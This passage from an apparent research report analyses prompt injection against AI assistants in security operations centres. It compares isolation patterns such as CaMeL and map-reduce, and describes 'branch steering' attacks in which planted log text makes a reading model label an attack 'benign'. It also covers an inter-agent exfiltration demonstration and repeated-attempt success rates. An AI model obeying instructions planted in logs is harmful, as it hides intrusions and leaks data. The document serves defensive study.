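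Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports advice from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Like Willison, they warn against giving one agent sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication. A SOC assistant needs the first two, so a separate component could do the lookups and receive only the address or domain to check. Even that component could leak a password if the model put one in the domain name, so software would have to confirm that the domain appeared in the evidence.

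The advice is also to limit each search to the user's permissions and to filter the results before the model receives them. This protects restricted records, but it does not stop the assistant from giving a false account of records the analyst is allowed to read.

### Separating hostile text from the tools

Some designers assume that the model will follow a planted instruction and build the system to limit the damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for doing this. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

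| Pattern | How it works | What planted text in a log can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the model |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any results | Change the values in those calls and the final summary |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each item, and a later step combines the restricted answers | Falsify the answer about its own item |
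| Dual model | One model plans and holds the tools, while another reads the text without any tools | Falsify what the reading model reports |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change values in the program, and which of its branches runs |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model processes the results | Much the same as before, because the pattern targets text in the request |

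CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines the dual-model and code patterns. Suppose an analyst asks it to check a blocked web request and block the source address if the request is malicious. The planning model sees only the analyst's instruction and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the record, has a reading model choose between "malicious" and "benign", and blocks the address if the answer is "malicious". The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and can refuse a tool call that breaks a policy.

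A sentence in the browser field can't make this program change the company's DNS records, because the program contains no such step. But it can make the reading model answer "benign", and the program then follows its plan and does nothing. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks in which untrusted data selects one of the paths already in the plan. CaMeL's guarantee about the plan allows such attacks, and in a SOC a false "benign" verdict may be all the attacker wants.

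Their tests measured how well CaMeL protects the plan without additional policies. CaMeL cut the average rate of successful attacks across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks exploited a gap between agents. In one demonstration, a database contained an instruction to email job applicants' details to an outsider. One agent summarised the data and pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan, although both agents had followed CaMeL's rules.

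Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels closed this gap and reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%. The guarantee still depends on the software tracking every way untrusted data can affect a value, and the current version misses some.

On 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes one agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby period instead, and the agent above it continued without detecting the error. In a SOC, that mistake could hide an attack even if the attacker had done nothing to manipulate the agents.

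### Checking a response plan before it runs

A written plan also lets defenders check a response before anything happens. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) added a step that models every path CaMeL's program could take and checks that each one obeys a set of rules. They tested it on a simplified SOC agent with seven rules, which required the agent, for example, to get approval before isolating a machine, to resolve or escalate every ticket it opened, and never to block an address taken from untrusted text.

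The check caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL can't easily express them, so the comparison shows what the check adds but doesn't measure how often CaMeL would fail in practice. The check can reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

A response can follow every rule and still be wrong. The study's safe plan checks the sender's reputation and scans the attachments, but then isolates the machine without using either result. One of the seven rules requires this isolation. An attacker who created a convincing false alert could therefore cause a healthy machine to be disconnected under a plan that passes every check, unless the person approving it noticed that the alert was false.

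### Whether isolation suits a SOC

Isolation suits routine responses best. If a SOC already knows which steps should follow a phishing report, the planning model can list them without reading the email. Isolation suits open-ended investigations much less well, because each search depends on what the last one found. A system could give the planning model only restricted facts after each search, such as an address or a yes-or-no answer, but the model then wouldn't receive the odd details that experienced analysts often follow up.

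These defences protect summaries least, because a model has to read the hostile text to summarise it, and removing that model's tools doesn't make the summary accurate. Having the model write code instead, as in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, limits how much hostile text it reads, but a planted line could still lead to wrong results.

Processing each document separately can at least limit the damage from an injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this approach, the map-reduce pattern, to an assistant that screens job applications. An instruction planted in one résumé can raise that candidate's score but can't lower anyone else's. They consider this tolerable, since a candidate could also get a higher score by submitting a very good-looking résumé.

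This reasoning doesn't apply to a SOC. An attacker trying to break into a database can't make the request harmless without giving up the attack, so they gain from a planted instruction that gets it labelled benign. Reading each record separately would stop the instruction from changing the verdict on other records, and would keep the fragments of a split instruction apart. However, the SOC would be less able to detect attacks that are visible only across many records, such as one password tried on hundreds of accounts. Ordinary code could count such patterns, but only those someone had thought to look for.

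A SOC could also let the model raise the severity that a conventional rule assigns, but never lower it. Planted text then could not hide an attack that the rule had caught. However, the model could no longer dismiss false alarms, and dismissing them is one of the main reasons for using it.

### Why a low success rate is not enough

Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts may fail against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

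$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With a 1% success rate and 200 attempts, this is $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$. An outsider can send 200 web requests in seconds.

| Success rate per attempt | Where the rate comes from | At least one success in 200 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | LogInject attacks that survived three combined defences | Over 99.9% | 8 |
| 1.5% | Claude Fable 5 without added defences | 95% | 46 |
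| 1% | Illustration | 87% | 69 |
| 0.4% | Highest rate compatible with GPT-5.5's zero successes | 55% | 173 |

The first row uses the rate from Karanjai and colleagues. The last row uses the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Peters-Gill and colleagues give for GPT-5.5. The model's true rate could be much lower, but 949 failed attempts are too few to show that.

Real attempts may not be independent. Pandey and Bhujang ran their model at temperature 0, at which it always chooses the most likely next token, so repeating an identical request would add little. Suppose only one wording in a hundred works, but it works every time. An attacker who repeats one randomly chosen wording 200 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 200 randomly chosen wordings has about an 87% chance.

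The Anthropic figures that VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest such dependence. One attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, 24 would have been enough for a 99% chance of at least one success. Repetition can also lower the success rate. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's small batches, several planted logs worked much less often than one. Failed attempts also give the defender a chance to notice the attack and block its source.

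An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because their success rate rises as they improve the wording. Outsiders who can't see the assistant's answers have to practise on a similar system first.

How often an injection must succeed depends on the attacker's goal. One success may be enough to run a command or steal a password. To hide an intrusion that sets off ten alerts, the attacker may have to deceive the model about all ten. At the 68% success rate for false authority on undefended labels, the chance of that is about 2% if the verdicts are independent, but it could be close to 68% if the same wording deceives the model each time. Using several different sensors and models helps most when they don't all fail on the same text.

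### Who should fix it

Security suppliers and researchers disagree about where the main responsibility lies. In their guidance, SANS and AWS put it on the organisations that build and run agents. They write that "the model is never the control" and want existing access systems to decide what an agent may read, according to Pogorelec. Cisco argues that no architectural fix for prompt injection has emerged and that one may never exist, so organisations should contain the damage with network controls and protection on individual machines. AWS and Cisco sell products of the kind they recommend, but the evidence on command execution and data theft supports much of their advice.

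Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that better models alone will make general-purpose agents safe. They see a larger role for application developers, who can build agents for narrow tasks and define which data to trust. A SOC that buys a finished product may be unable to make those choices. It can restrict the product's account, but it can't easily add a planning model or find out which fields the product puts in the model's context.

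The companies whose logs carry the attacks also have limited options, as the services in Tenet's GhostJacking demonstrations acknowledged, but they can record which fields outsiders control. If the SIEM discards that information, neither the assistant's developer nor the SOC can reliably restore it.

The Emerging Evaluations Project divides the work more evenly. It recommends that model developers preserve the distinction between trusted instructions and untrusted content, and that organisations deploying the models control the data that enters the context. It also suggests that regulators and buyers ask for tests with poisoned logs, and for documents showing where a person must review the output and where the output can trigger an action.

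The evidence favours dividing responsibility this way over assigning it to one group. The organisation running an assistant can do most to prevent command execution and data theft, because it controls permissions and outbound traffic. It can do much less about convincing false summaries. Reducing those requires models that treat log text as evidence rather than instructions, SIEMs that preserve provenance, and products that show analysts the original records. Buyers can ask for all three and, before relying on the summaries, test the product by planting harmless instructions in their own logs.
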